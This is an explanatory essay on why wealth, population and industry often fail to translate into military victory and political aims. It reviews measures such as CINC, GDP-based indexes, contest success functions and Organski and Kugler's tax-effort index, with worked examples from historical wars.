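# Why wealth, population and industry often fail to become military power and political control

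## What does it mean to convert resources into power?

Converting resources into power means turning wealth, people and industry into military forces, using those forces to win battles, and using those victories to achieve a political aim. A state with more resources than its rival can usually field a larger and better-equipped force, because its soldiers, weapons and supplies come from its population and economy. Scholars of international relations have therefore long ranked countries by their resources. The side with more resources does usually win its wars, but it loses often enough that its defeats need explaining. Rich countries have lost to poor ones, and some have beaten an enemy's army without getting what they fought for. A conversion loss is the part of a resource advantage that disappears at some step of conversion.

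In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), the political scientist David Baldwin wrote that predictions based on power failed so often that the failure deserved a label, and he suggested "the paradox of unrealized power". His best-known example is Vietnam, where the United States, which one of President Johnson's advisers kept calling the greatest power in the world, lost to "a band of night-riders in black pajamas". In other examples, the parties did not fight each other. Israel had a great deal of influence over American foreign policy, and the Arab states successfully defied Washington.

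### Resources and outcomes

Part of the puzzle comes from the word "power", which people use for what a state has and also for what it gets done.

In *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer treats power as something a state has, and divides it into latent and military power. Latent power is the wealth, population and industry from which a state could build military forces. Military power is the forces it already has, measured against those of its rivals. When he wrote, Japan had a large, rich economy but a small military, and depended heavily on the United States for its security. Latent power is also smaller than total output, because a government can spend only what its people do not need to live on. Britain and Russia had similar gross national products (the value of everything a country produces in a year) for much of the century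 before 1914, but Russia had less available for military forces because its peasants consumed a large part of what it produced.

Turning latent power into military forces also takes time. According to *Military Power Potential*, an article in the *International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences* (1968), Germany's munitions output in 1939 was only 20 per cent of its 1944 volume. A state that loses in the first weeks of a war cannot use most of its latent power.

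The other meaning of power concerns what a state gets done. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), gave the definition that most political scientists start from: A's power over B is A's ability to make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would keep to the right anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic down a side street does. Dahl put this as a difference between two probabilities:

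M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A acts, p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not act, and M is the amount of A's power. Suppose the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. The president's power over that vote through a television appeal is 0.3. M can be negative, as with a boy who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn. In Dahl's scheme, resources are only the "base" of power, which he calls inert because it has no effect until someone exploits it.

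Counting resources is useful because an analyst can do it before a war starts, but it is an unreliable guide to who will win. *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (Tellis, Bially and colleagues, 2000), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Army, points out that it is often unclear which resources matter, or whether their owner can use them. Some indexes rated the Soviet Union and Iraq as fairly strong powers before the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq's forces proved ineffectual in war.

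Mearsheimer defends measuring power by resources, though he accepts that the side with more of them can lose. More resources improve the odds, he argues, especially in long wars of attrition, but strategy, intelligence, resolve, weather and disease can outweigh them. His main example is Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. The French front-line armies had 449,000 men against 211,000 Russians, and their troops were better. The Russians retreated, burned the country behind them and refused to surrender even after Napoleon took Moscow. By January 1813 he had 93,000 men left to fight. About 470,000 had died and another 100,000 were prisoners, while total Russian losses were 150,000.

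Measuring power by outcomes implies that Russia was stronger than France in 1812 and that North Vietnam was stronger than the United States, which Mearsheimer finds implausible. His more basic objection is that if the winner is by definition the more powerful side, nobody can assess the balance of power before the fighting ends, and power cannot explain why that side won. Tellis and colleagues add that when one side threatens another and gets what it wants, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the threat had any effect, because the threatened side may have changed its mind for its own reasons.

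Joseph Nye (2011), in *Power and Foreign Policy*, concludes that no single definition of power suits every purpose and that many analysts have confused power as resources with power as changed behaviour. The study of conversion needs both definitions, because the process starts with resources and is supposed to end in changed behaviour. Nye calls this process "power conversion", a term that presupposes a state can have plenty of resources and still do little to change how others behave.

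### Was it badly played, or the wrong hand?

Baldwin considers two explanations of the paradox. The first is that conversion failed because the state's leaders lacked the skill or the will to use the resources they had. People reason this way when they say that the Arabs had the tanks but didn't know how to use them, or that the Americans had the bombs but lacked the nerve to use them. On this view, better generals or firmer politicians would have won.

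In the second explanation, the resources never suited the task, like a great bridge hand in a game of poker. Aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack but be useless for rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship that North Korea seized in 1968. The analyst was wrong to assume that a country strong in one situation would be strong in another.

An analyst has to specify both the scope of power, which is what actor A wants done, and its domain, which is who A wants to do it. (Dahl's article uses "domain" to mean the resources behind the power.) Keeping foreign armies off one's territory and winning the loyalty of villagers on another continent differ in both scope and domain, and a force built for the first may do nothing for the second. Baldwin compares the analyst to someone judging whether an architect has enough materials, who can judge better after learning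 whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

How much this matters depends on fungibility, or how easily a resource that works for one purpose can serve another. Money is highly fungible, so the owner of an oil field can sell it and use the proceeds to buy a factory, pay a farmer or pay taxes. Political resources have no common currency. In Baldwin's example, a government that can deter a nuclear attack cannot trade some of that ability for leadership of the Third World. He grants that money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats work in many settings, but he thinks no political resource is nearly as fungible as money is for buying things.

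A resource can even reduce its owner's power. A mayoral candidate in New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose the election. Weapons designed for a surprise first strike can weaken deterrence, since an enemy who fears losing its own weapons to such a strike has a reason to attack first. *Soft Power* (Nye, 1990) argues that Japan could easily have afforded a large conventional or nuclear force, but that the political damage at home and the reaction abroad might have left it less able to get what it wanted. Having more bombers, unlike having more money, therefore can't be assumed to be better.

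Baldwin prefers the second explanation, mainly because the first, a lack of skill or will, can never be proved wrong. However badly analysts overrate a country, they can always blame its leaders afterwards. He imagines someone who is puzzled that a country with so many two-headed goats and so much smog lost World War III, and who blames a lack of skill or commitment. He also objects that the first explanation draws attention to A, who is trying to exert power, when the reason for failure may lie with B, the target. If A threatens to beat B and B does not give in, an observer can say that A made the threat clumsily, but if B is a masochist, the threat would have failed however skilfully A made it.

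Baldwin's main target is a formula that Ray Cline, a former senior official at the CIA and the State Department, published in 1975:

Perceived power = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

Cline calculated a country's power as (C + E + M) × (S + W), where C is population and territory, E is economic capability, M is military capability, S is strategic purpose and W is the will to pursue the strategy. He gave American strategy 0.3 and Soviet strategy 0.8, and the total scores were 35 for the United States and 67.5 for the Soviet Union. Because the sum of S and W multiplies everything else, a judgment about strategy and will can nearly double a country's score or halve it. The score also doesn't show what the country has the power to do, or to whom.

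Baldwin's argument against careless use of the first explanation is strong, but it does not show that skill and will are unimportant. He says himself that an estimate of a country's capabilities should include the probability of successful conversion. He objects to bringing it in after the defeat. His own approach also has a drawback. If every resource is specific to its situation, general comparisons between countries become almost impossible, and Tellis and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on context leads to a separate explanation for every case. They add that the best defenders of the contextual view would respond with separate yardsticks for a few broad areas, such as the economy and high politics. Baldwin proposes that analysts start by assuming that resources do not transfer between situations, and drop the assumption wherever the evidence shows that they do.

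The two explanations are also harder to separate than the card games suggest. *Soft Power* (2026), an essay about Nye's ideas that shares the title of his article, points out that the United States destroyed Saddam Hussein's regime within weeks of invading Iraq in 2003, but could not make Iraqis accept an American occupation as legitimate or embrace liberal democracy. The United States seems to have held the wrong hand. Someone who favours the first explanation can answer that a better-planned occupation, with troops trained for it, would have done much better. Both explanations fit an army with the wrong training, because it is the wrong resource for the job and its leaders could have trained it differently.

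How well a government can convert resources into power depends a good deal on how much time it has. Drezner (2019), in *Power*, argues that resources are least fungible in a crisis and become more fungible over long periods. During a crisis, a government has to use the forces and alliances it already has, but over a decade it can use tax revenue to build a different kind of army. Having the wrong mix of resources is therefore a stronger explanation for failure in a short confrontation than in a long war, where it is fairer to ask why the government did not develop a better mix.

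### The steps from an economy to a political aim

Tellis and colleagues offer the most detailed breakdown of the military part of conversion. They separate three things that a count of troops and tanks runs together:

- Strategic resources are what the government hands to its armed forces: budgets, people, bases, research institutions, an arms industry and equipment.
- Conversion capability is what turns these into a working force. It includes a strategy that fits the threats the country faces, workable relations between soldiers and politicians, contact with foreign militaries, doctrine, training, organisation, and the capacity to innovate.
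- Combat proficiency is what the force can then do. The authors use a scale that their RAND colleague Jeffrey Isaacson and others developed. For ground forces it starts with ambushes and sniping and rises through operations that combine infantry, armour and artillery to several corps fighting around the clock in any weather.

To move up the scale, a force needs both better equipment and the training and organisation to use that equipment together. An army that buys modern tanks but never practises using them with its infantry and artillery stays near the bottom.

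The framework deliberately stops there. It was designed to help intelligence analysts profile possible rivals of the United States, so it separates a country's power from whether the country gets its way. It also does not weight the components or add them into a score. That makes it a good guide to the middle of the process, but it explains little about the outcome.

Scholars disagree about whmilitary capability is the ultimate form of power. Tellis and colleagues call it the ultimate yardstick of national power, and Mearsheimer defines power largely in military terms because force is the last resort in international politics. Baldwin thinks the idea of an "ultimate" form of power makes little sense, since most states settle most disputes without force, and force can backfire. He suspects, but does not claim to have shown, that the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 caused resentment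 that did not help communism in Eastern Europe in the long run. Baldwin's view is more useful for studying conversion, because a state can win every battle and still fail to turn its military strength into the political result it wanted.

The process has six stages: economy, revenue, forces, battle, war outcome and political aim. In an invented example of how losses build up between them, country A starts with ten times the resources of country B and keeps 70 per cent of its remaining advantage at each step.

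| Stage | What it takes to get there | A's advantage over B |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | (starting point) | 10 to 1 |
| Revenue | The government taxes or borrows | 7 to 1 |
| Forces | Money and recruits become trained, equipped units | 4.9 to 1 |
| Battle | The units fight well against this enemy | 3.4 to 1 |
| War outcome | Battles add up to victory before the country gives up | 2.4 to 1 |
| Political aim | The people concerned do what A wanted | 1.7 to 1 |

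No single loss looks disastrous, but after five steps A has only a sixth of its original lead. If A kept 63 per cent at each step, its tenfold advantage would be gone. The last two rows show only the direction of change, because nobody can measure political success in the same units as tax revenue. The percentages are relative to B, which has losses of its own, so A's advantage grows at any step where B wastes more.

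Multiplication can also represent both of Baldwin's explanations. Poor skill or weak will lowers the percentage at some step, and training or determination can raise it again. If a resource does not suit the aim, the number in the last step is near zero, and a bigger economy at the start hardly changes the result.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, but the same fault can appear at several of them. A government that cannot collect taxes honestly may well also have trouble paying its soldiers and choosing good officers. Suppose half of all countries keep 90 per cent of their advantage at every step and the other half keep 50 per cent. The average at each step is still 70 per cent, but a tenfold advantage now ends as 5.9 to 1 for the first group and 0.3 to 1 for the second, so neither group resembles the average country in the table.

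Later steps also feed back into earlier ones. Tellis and colleagues describe a continual cycle between resources and the institutions that use them, in which governments depend on the resources they help to produce. In Nye's example of the cycle working in a ruler's favour, an eighteenth-century king with a full treasury could buy infantry, conquer a province and refill the treasury from it. Frederick II of Prussia did roughly this when he seized Silesia from Austria in 1740. The cycle can also work against a ruler, as when a lost battle frightens lenders and taxpayers and the next army is smaller as a result. But defeat sometimes improves conversion. According to one theory that Tellis and colleagues review, armed forces that have recently suffered a conspicuous failure are among the most likely to innovate.

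## How often does the side with more resources win?

When two countries fight each other without allies, the one with more resources wins about seven times in ten, according to *The Power of Nations* (2018), in which the political scientist Michael Beckley tested several measures of resources on wars between 1816 and 2010. Beckley argues that some of the exceptions are errors of measurement. The usual measures count everything a country produces and every soldier it fields, although much of that output keeps its own people alive and many of those soldiers keep order at home.

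### What GDP and CINC count

Gross domestic product (GDP), a country's annual output, is the simplest measure of a country's resources. Its defenders assume that a government can move output from civilian to military use when a threat appears. *Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) explains that, on this assumption, military and civilian capacity don't need to be counted separately. GDP figures also go back a long way, largely because the economic historian Angus Maddison spent years estimating them.

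The Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC) is the most widely used index. It combines six quantities: total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* has a score for each state in each year from 1816 to 2022. To calculate it, the researchers take the country's share of the world total for each quantity and average the six shares:

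CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

Suppose a country has 12 per cent of the world's people, 6 per cent of its city dwellers, 9 per cent of its soldiers, 6 per cent of its military spending, 5 per cent of its iron and steel and 4 per cent of its energy use. These six shares average 7 per cent, so the country's score is 0.07.

Three of the six quantities (people, city dwellers and soldiers) depend heavily on population size, so a country with many poor people can score well. By CINC, China overtook the United States in 1995, which Fisunoglu and colleagues regard as plainly wrong. They also think the index greatly exaggerated the Soviet Union's power before 1990, because it put so much of its economy into its armed forces. Each score is a share of a world total, so scores shift whenever states join or leave the international system. Scores are also sensitive to mistakes. In an earlier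 version, a typing error that gave Russia about 15 million soldiers in 2000 instead of 1 million was alone enough to raise its score from 0.05 to 0.11.

### Deducting the costs

Beckley calls GDP and CINC gross measures because they add up a country's assets without subtracting what it costs to run the country. He deducts three kinds of cost:

- Production costs are what a country uses up or damages in making its output, such as raw materials and clean water.
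- Welfare costs are what it spends on keeping its people alive and healthy, including food, health care and schooling.
- Security costs are what it spends on policing its own territory and protecting its people, including the troops it cannot send elsewhere because they are holding down a restless province.

All three tend to rise with population, so a large poor country, like Russia before 1914, may rank high on them but have only a small surplus to use against a rival.

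Nobody has records of these costs for every country over two centuries. Beckley therefore uses a proxy, in which GDP stands for the size of an economy and GDP per capita (output per person) stands roughly for its efficiency:

Net index = GDP × (GDP / population) = GDP² / population

Suppose country A has 1 billion people and a GDP of 2 trillion dollars, while country B has 100 million people and a GDP of 1 trillion dollars. A produces 2,000 dollars per person and B produces 10,000. A has 67 per cent of their combined GDP but only about 29 per cent of their combined net index, which is GDP multiplied by GDP per person. B therefore has half of A's resources when measured by GDP, but two and a half times as much when measured by the net index.

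Surplus domestic product deducts costs more literally and gives a different answer. *Bread Before Guns or Butter* (Anders, Fariss and Markowitz, 2020) proposes this measure, which is GDP minus the cost of bare subsistence, set at three dollars a day per inhabitant. That takes about 1.1 trillion dollars from A and 0.11 trillion from B.

| Measure | A | B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
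| GDP | $2 trillion | $1 trillion | 67% |
| GDP minus subsistence | $0.91 trillion | $0.89 trillion | 50% |
| GDP × GDP per capita (A set to 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 29% |

Subtracting the cost of food and shelter makes the two countries equal, but Beckley's proxy puts B far ahead, mostly because of its formula. If a country's output doubles while its population stays the same, the proxy quadruples. If its population doubles while its output stays the same, the proxy halves. Squaring GDP is a convenient way to give more weight to rich countries, but there is no strong reason for the exponent to be exactly two.

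Fisunoglu and colleagues doubt that poor countries' resources should be discounted in this way at all. North Vietnam was far poorer than South Vietnam but mobilised its people much more effectively. They object to surplus domestic product, but their objection applies more strongly to Beckley's proxy, which discounts poor countries' resources more heavily.

### Two centuries of wars and disputes

Beckley checked how often the side ahead on each measure won in 54 two-sided wars and 276 militarised disputes. These disputes are confrontations where a state threatens, displays or uses force, usually without going to war.

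| Measure | Wars won by the side that was ahead | Disputes won by the side that was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| GDP × GDP per capita | 78% | 70% |

The net proxy did best in both columns, but its lead in wars is only four or five cases. It correctly predicted the winner in 42 of 54 wars (78 per cent), against 37 or 38 for the other two measures. At best, the proxy was right in every war where it and CINC predicted different winners. That would be four out of four, a result that coin tosses would produce once in 16 attempts. The disputes are better evidence, since the proxy's lead there is about 16 cases.

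Even if the gain is real, it does not show that Beckley's explanation is right. Rich countries may win because, as he argues, they have more left over after feeding and policing their people. But they may also win because their soldiers have better education, equipment and training, and Beckley himself (2010) found that armies from more developed countries tended to do better in battle. GDP per capita would improve the predictions in either case. Under the first explanation, poor countries have fewer resources than they appear to have, while under the second they use their resources less well.

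Henderson and Bayer, in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, also found that wealthier states were more likely to win wars against other states, but that military capabilities had a larger effect than wealth. Democracy also made victory more likely, but had the smallest effect of the three. States with greater capabilities were more likely to win whether or not they were wealthier or democratic.

### China against Britain and Japan

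China before 1945 had enormous gross resources and kept losing wars. Maddison estimated its GDP in 1890 at about 205 billion dollars and Japan's at about 41 billion, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. China had roughly 380 million people and Japan 40 million, so output per person was about 540 dollars in China and 1,010 in Japan. In 1894 the two countries went to war over Korea. Japan won within nine months, and China had to give up Taiwan and pay a large indemnity.

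On these figures China had five times Japan's GDP but only 2.7 times its net index. The net index narrows the gap, but a forecaster using it would still have picked China to win in 1894. China may have lost partly because it fought with only some of its forces. The northern fleet and the armies near the capital did most of the fighting, while the southern fleets largely stayed out. Measures of a country's resources, whether gross or net, don't account for provincial commanders who withhold their ships.

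When Japan launched a full invasion of China in 1937, China's GDP was about 296 billion dollars and Japan's was about 165 billion. But Japan produced 2,315 dollars per person against China's 580, so China's net index (GDP multiplied by GDP per person) was less than half of Japan's. Japan took Beijing, Shanghai and Nanjing within six months. The Chinese government retreated inland and refused to surrender, and Japan was still fighting there when it lost the wider war in 1945. Japan's higher net index was consistent with its early victories but was a poor guide to whether it would achieve its aims.

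The Opium Wars fit Beckley's argument somewhat better. In 1850, between the two wars, China's GDP was almost four times Britain's, but their net indexes were about equal. Britain won the first war (1839–42), gaining Hong Kong and access to five ports. It won the second (1856–60) alongside France, and fewer than 20,000 British and French troops took Beijing. During the second war, the Chinese government was also fighting the Taiping rebellion, a civil war that killed at least 20 million people, so its security costs were immense. Britain's aims were also limited to ports and trading terms, which it could extract by threatening a few cities, and it did not try to govern China.

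### Better predictions from the same data

In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) criticise the standard measure more harshly than Beckley does. They found that the capability ratio, which compares two countries' CINC scores, is barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes end. This is compatible with Beckley's 64 per cent because that figure covers only disputes that somebody won, and most disputes end in stalemate. A measure that is fairly good at picking the winner can still be nearly useless for predicting whether a dispute will have one.

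Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, from the same data. The algorithm found which combinations of the data had gone with which outcomes, instead of averaging six shares with equal weights. The new score predicted outcomes about ten times better than the capability ratio. When they used it in the models from 18 earlier studies that had included the standard measure as a control, the models usually fitted better.

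Raw data on population, steel and soldiers therefore contain much more information about who wins than CINC captures. Some apparent failures to turn resources into power may be cases where the index mismeasured the balance of resources. But a score that an algorithm has learned from past results also reflects whatever tends to accompany resources, such as better training in industrial countries. It can estimate the odds in a dispute well without showing whether a side lacked resources or failed to use them.

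Another response is to count weapons. In *Material military power*, Souva (2023) objects that the common measures concentrate on latent power and include major weapons only indirectly. His index covers 1865 to 2019 and consists mainly of armaments: warships, aircraft, land weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Because it measures the forces a country already has, it suits short wars better than GDP does. Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816 2023* covers 29 technologies, from small arms to armed drones, and includes an overall level of arms technology for each country. Comparing such measures with GDP could help show where countries lose their advantage. A country with a large economy but few modern weapons has lost it before any fighting starts, while the problem for a well-armed country that keeps losing arises later.

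### The wars that never happened

All these tests use only conflicts that took place, and countries do not choose their conflicts at random. A weak state that expects to lose will often give in without fighting. In a hypothetical case, 100 strong states each make a demand of a weak one, and the strong side would win 90 of the 100 possible wars. Seventy of the weak states correctly expect to lose and give in. The other 30 fight, and the strong side wins 20 of those wars. A historian who looks only at the wars finds that the strong side won 67 per cent of them, although it would have won 90 per cent if every weak state had fought.

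This kind of selection effect makes resources look less useful than they are. Others make resources look more useful, such as when strong states avoid wars that they expect to go badly and so keep likely defeats out of the record. The net effect is hard to know because nobody lists the demands that governments considered but never made. Data on disputes short of war help a little, since they include some cases where one side backed down, but they miss cases where a state gave way quietly.

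Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues using DOE scores and reversed its conclusion. They found that conflict is always most likely when the state that benefits least from the existing arrangement has most of the power. The record of past conflicts therefore includes an unusually large number of strong, dissatisfied states, and may be a poor guide to what happens when a strong state is content.

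Beckley's war figures also leave out wars between coalitions, including both world wars. A coalition's power is hard to measure because it is less than its members' combined resources would suggest, since members free ride on one another. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025), by Kenkel and Ramsay, models how much effort each member puts in when each would rather leave the effort to the others. Kenkel and Ramsay fitted the model to data on how international disputes escalated and ended, and estimated each country's force multiplier, meaning how much military effect it gets from given capabilities. Demographic and economic characteristics mattered more for the multiplier than the type of government or geopolitical considerations.

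This finding supports using resources to predict the outcomes of wars, and it supports Beckley's view that the kind of economy matters as well as its size. It also means that a coalition whose combined GDP is twice its enemy's may have much less than a two-to-one advantage on the battlefield.

### How much do resources decide?

A win rate on its own does not show how large the winners' advantages were. Winning 70 per cent of wars would be impressive for a side with slightly more resources than its opponent and disappointing for one with a hundred times more. Economists who study conflict use a contest success function, which gives the probability of winning for any ratio of resources:

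p = rᵐ / (1 + rᵐ)

Here p is the stronger side's chance of winning, r is its resources divided by the weaker side's, and m measures how strongly resources affect the outcome. If m is zero, each side has an even chance of winning, whatever its resources. When m is very large, even a small advantage in resources makes victory nearly certain. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) calls m the "mass effect parameter".

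*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes one way to derive the formula. Each side's performance equals its military capacity multiplied by a random factor, and the side that performs better wins. A low m corresponds to a random factor that varies enormously and so often outweighs the difference in capacity. If the random factor varies little, the side with more capacity nearly always wins.

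To find m from a win rate, it helps to write the formula in terms of odds, since p / (1 − p) = rᵐ. If the stronger side wins 70 per cent of wars at a ratio of 10 to 1, then:

m = ln(0.7 / 0.3) / ln(10) ≈ 0.37

This is an illustration, not an estimate, because it uses one round win rate and one ratio. The 70 per cent win rate is, however, close to what Ivan Arreguín-Toft found for very unequal wars in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001).

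| Resource ratio | Stronger side wins if m = 0.37 | If m = 1 | If m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 56% | 67% | 89% |
| 10 to 1 | 70% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 100 to 1 | 85% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With m at 0.37, a country's chance of winning rises very slowly as its resources grow. It would need almost 400 times its opponent's resources to have a 90 per cent chance.

The 70 per cent win rate could come from a low m, which would mean that war is mostly luck, or from the stronger side using its resources less effectively. Jia and Skaperdas discuss a version of the formula in which each side's resources have a different effectiveness. Suppose that m is 1 and the stronger side gets only 23 per cent as much out of each unit of resources as the weaker side does. Its tenfold lead shrinks to 2.3 to 1, and it again wins 70 per cent of the time. At other ratios, the two explanations predict different results.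 With equal resources, the inefficient side would win only 19 per cent of wars, whereas it would win half if luck explained everything. With a hundred times the resources, it would win 96 per cent instead of 85. An analyst therefore needs win rates at several ratios, and some idea of which countries waste their resources, before attributing the results to either luck or inefficiency.

The ratio may also be the wrong thing to measure. Hirshleifer proposes an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

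p = 1 / (1 + exp[−k × (stronger side's resources − weaker side's resources)])

The constant k has the same role as m. In the ratio formula, 10 units against 1 gives the same odds as 100 against 10. In the difference formula with k at 0.04, the stronger side's chance of winning is 59 per cent in the first case and 97 per cent in the second. Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to fit an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and weapons keep working, and the difference formula to fit wars with refuges, poor information, and a winner who gets tired or distracted.

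The choice of form changes what the theory predicts about surrender. In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything if its opponent commits anything, so some resistance is always better than none. In the difference form, giving up can be the best choice, because even an unopposed winner has difficulty finding and seizing everything. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66 units of effort and the second commits none, but the second still keeps about 7 per cent of the prize. Weak states do sometimes submit without a fight, so the ratio form leaves out a possibility that matters for selection effects.

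Few researchers have tried to estimate these functions from real wars. Hwang compared the two forms using battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, and Jia and Skaperdas report that the ratio form fitted the seventeenth-century battles. Most such work uses a data set of battles since 1600 in which military historians graded each side's leadership, morale and logistics. The historians already knew who had won, which may have influenced their grades. The ratio of forces also depends partly on the result, because an army that is winning easily may send fewer troops and one that is losing badly may withdraw. Weapons have changed so much since 1600 that a single value of m for the whole period may not mean much.

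For whole wars, the answer also depends on whether r compares what the two countries own or what they commit. Suppose a country has an economy 100 times larger than its enemy's but puts 2 per cent of it into the war, while the enemy puts in 20 per cent. The ratio of committed resources is 10 to 1, and if m is 1 the larger country has a 91 per cent chance of winning. An analyst who used the ratio of the two economies, 100, would calculate from the same 91 per cent that m was 0.5 and conclude that resources matter half as much as they do.

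## How much of its economy can a government turn to war?

A country that puts only 2 per cent of its economy into a war may not want to put in more, or its government may be unable to collect more. Some governments have too few tax officials, and others face powerful subjects who refuse to pay. In *The War Ledger* (1980), the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued that forecasts of war had left out governments' ability to extract resources. They thought the likely winner depends on the size of each economy and how well each political system can mobilise it.

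Organski and Kugler (1977) concluded in *Estimating Outcomes and Consequences of Interstate Wars*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency, that a poor country could be far more developed politically than economically. Their example was China, which was collapsing in 1949 after a long civil war, yet two years later was fighting the United States to a draw in Korea. Its population, land and productivity had hardly changed, but it had a new government that could organise peasants and collect their savings. They considered a government capable if it could reach the people under its rule ("penetration") and take resources from them ("extraction"), even if it was undemocratic, unpopular or unstable.

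They wanted to measure both how far a government reaches into people's lives and how much it extracts from them, but they managed to measure only extraction, using tax revenue. Few poor countries had reliable counts of taxpayers, and election turnout was a bad substitute for measuring reach, because a government may bring villagers to the polls every few years and otherwise hardly touch their lives.

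### Expected taxes and actual taxes

Taxes as a share of output are a poor guide to a government's ability to collect taxes, because some economies are much easier to tax than others. Subsistence farmers eat most of what they grow, and an official can hardly put a value on it. Exports and mining are easier to tax, because exports pass through a few ports and a handful of large firms usually do the mining. Organski and Kugler therefore borrowed a method from economists who studied public finance. They estimated what a government with a given kind of economy would normally collect, then compared that with what it did collect.

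For the first step they ran a regression on 38 countries, nearly all of them developing ones, between 1950 and 1974. *Index of Political Development*, the first appendix to the book, explains the same procedure. The regression in the 1977 report gives this equation:

Expected tax = 11.66 + 0.230Y + 0.128X − 0.143F + 0.119M + 23.87C

Expected tax is a percentage of gross national product (GNP). Y is the year, counting 1950 as 1. X is exports as a percentage of GNP, and F and M are farming and mining as percentages of gross domestic product. C is 1 for a centrally planned economy and 0 for any other. Only three of the 38 countries (China, North Korea and North Vietnam) had planned economies, so the expected figure for each of them depends heavily on the other two.

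Country A is an invented market economy in 1970, where exports are 20 per cent of output, farming 30 per cent and mining 5 per cent. Its expected tax is 11.66 + 4.83 + 2.56 − 4.29 + 0.60, or about 15.4 per cent of GNP. If the government collects 23.1 per cent, its "tax effort" is 23.1 / 15.4 = 1.5. A score of 1 means that a government collects as much as expected given the structure of its economy. Later researchers call this ratio relative political capacity.

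Organski and Kugler then used the ratio to adjust the size of the economy and the value of foreign aid:

Power = GNP × (tax effort)^1.75 + foreign aid × tax effort

Tax effort has an exponent in the first term because a government has to both collect its own country's resources and direct them to the right place. Organski and Kugler could not measure how well governments directed resources, so they assumed that those good at collecting them were also good at directing them. An exponent of 2 would have treated the two tasks as equally hard, but they chose 1.75 because they thought directing resources was somewhat easier. Aid arrives already collected, so the formula multiplies it by tax effort only once.

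Suppose country A is at war with country B. B has the same economic structure as A, twice the output and five times the foreign aid, but a much weaker tax system.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| GNP | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected taxes | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Actual taxes | 23.1% | 12.3% |
| Tax effort | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GNP × (tax effort)^1.75 | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Foreign aid | $1 billion | $5 billion |
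| Foreign aid × tax effort | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Power | 21.8 | 17.5 |

Before the correction B leads by 25 to 11, and afterwards A leads by about a quarter. A's lead depends on the exponent of 1.75, though. With an exponent of 1, B would still lead, by 20 to 16.5. The 1.75 was chosen by judgment, not estimated from data, so a close result from this formula is weak evidence of which side is ahead.

### Four conflicts

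Organski and Kugler tested the formula on the Arab-Israeli wars, the Vietnam War, the Korean War and the 1962 war between China and India. They wanted conflicts in which both sides fought as hard as they could and stood to lose territory. They also looked for cases where the older measures gave the wrong answer. Measured by GNP, for example, Egypt had 61 per cent of the two countries' combined power before the 1967 war and Israel had 39 per cent.

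| Conflict | Stronger side by GNP | Stronger side by the corrected index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel against its Arab neighbours, 1967 | Arab states | About equal | Israel won |
| Israel against its Arab neighbours, 1973 | Arab states | Israel, by a wide margin | Israel won |
| Vietnam, during the main American effort | South | About equal | Stalemate |
| Vietnam, after the American withdrawal | South | North | North won |
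| Korea, 1951–52 | South | South, by 1.2 or 1.3 to 1 | Stalemate |
| China against India, 1962 | China, by 2 or 3 to 1 | China, by 10 to 50 to 1 | China won |

Organski and Kugler counted GNP as right about one of the four conflicts and the corrected index as right about all four. That count is generous. They predicted that the winner would have resources "at least equal or superior" to the loser's, and that two equal sides would fight to a draw. The index rated the two sides about equal both in 1967, when Israel won in six days, and in Korea, where nobody won, so an equal rating doesn't predict either result. They guessed that Israel's surprise air attack explained the speed of its victory, which is reasonable but has nothing to do with taxes.

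Two other results do not count as clear predictions. Israel was weaker than its neighbours on the index in 1956, but Britain and France fought alongside it, so its victory is weak evidence of its own strength. In the first year of the Korean War, North Korea scored much lower than the South on the index, yet it routed the South's army. Organski and Kugler blamed poor data and the many foreign interventions that year. This leaves three clear predictions of a winner: Israel in 1973, North Vietnam after the Americans left, and China in 1962. GNP alone also correctly predicted China's victory.

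The result for Vietnam depends on how Organski and Kugler counted the American contribution. They multiplied all of it by South Vietnam's tax effort, reasoning that the Americans were operating in a setting that their client controlled. But much of it never went to the South Vietnamese government, because the United States ran its own operations with its own troops. If South Vietnam's tax effort was 0.6, a billion dollars spent on American bombers counted as 600 million. Some discount is reasonable, since an army depends on the government whose territory it is defending. However, the fuel for those bombers didn't pass through the ministries in Saigon, so South Vietnam's tax collection is a strange way to estimate how much was lost.

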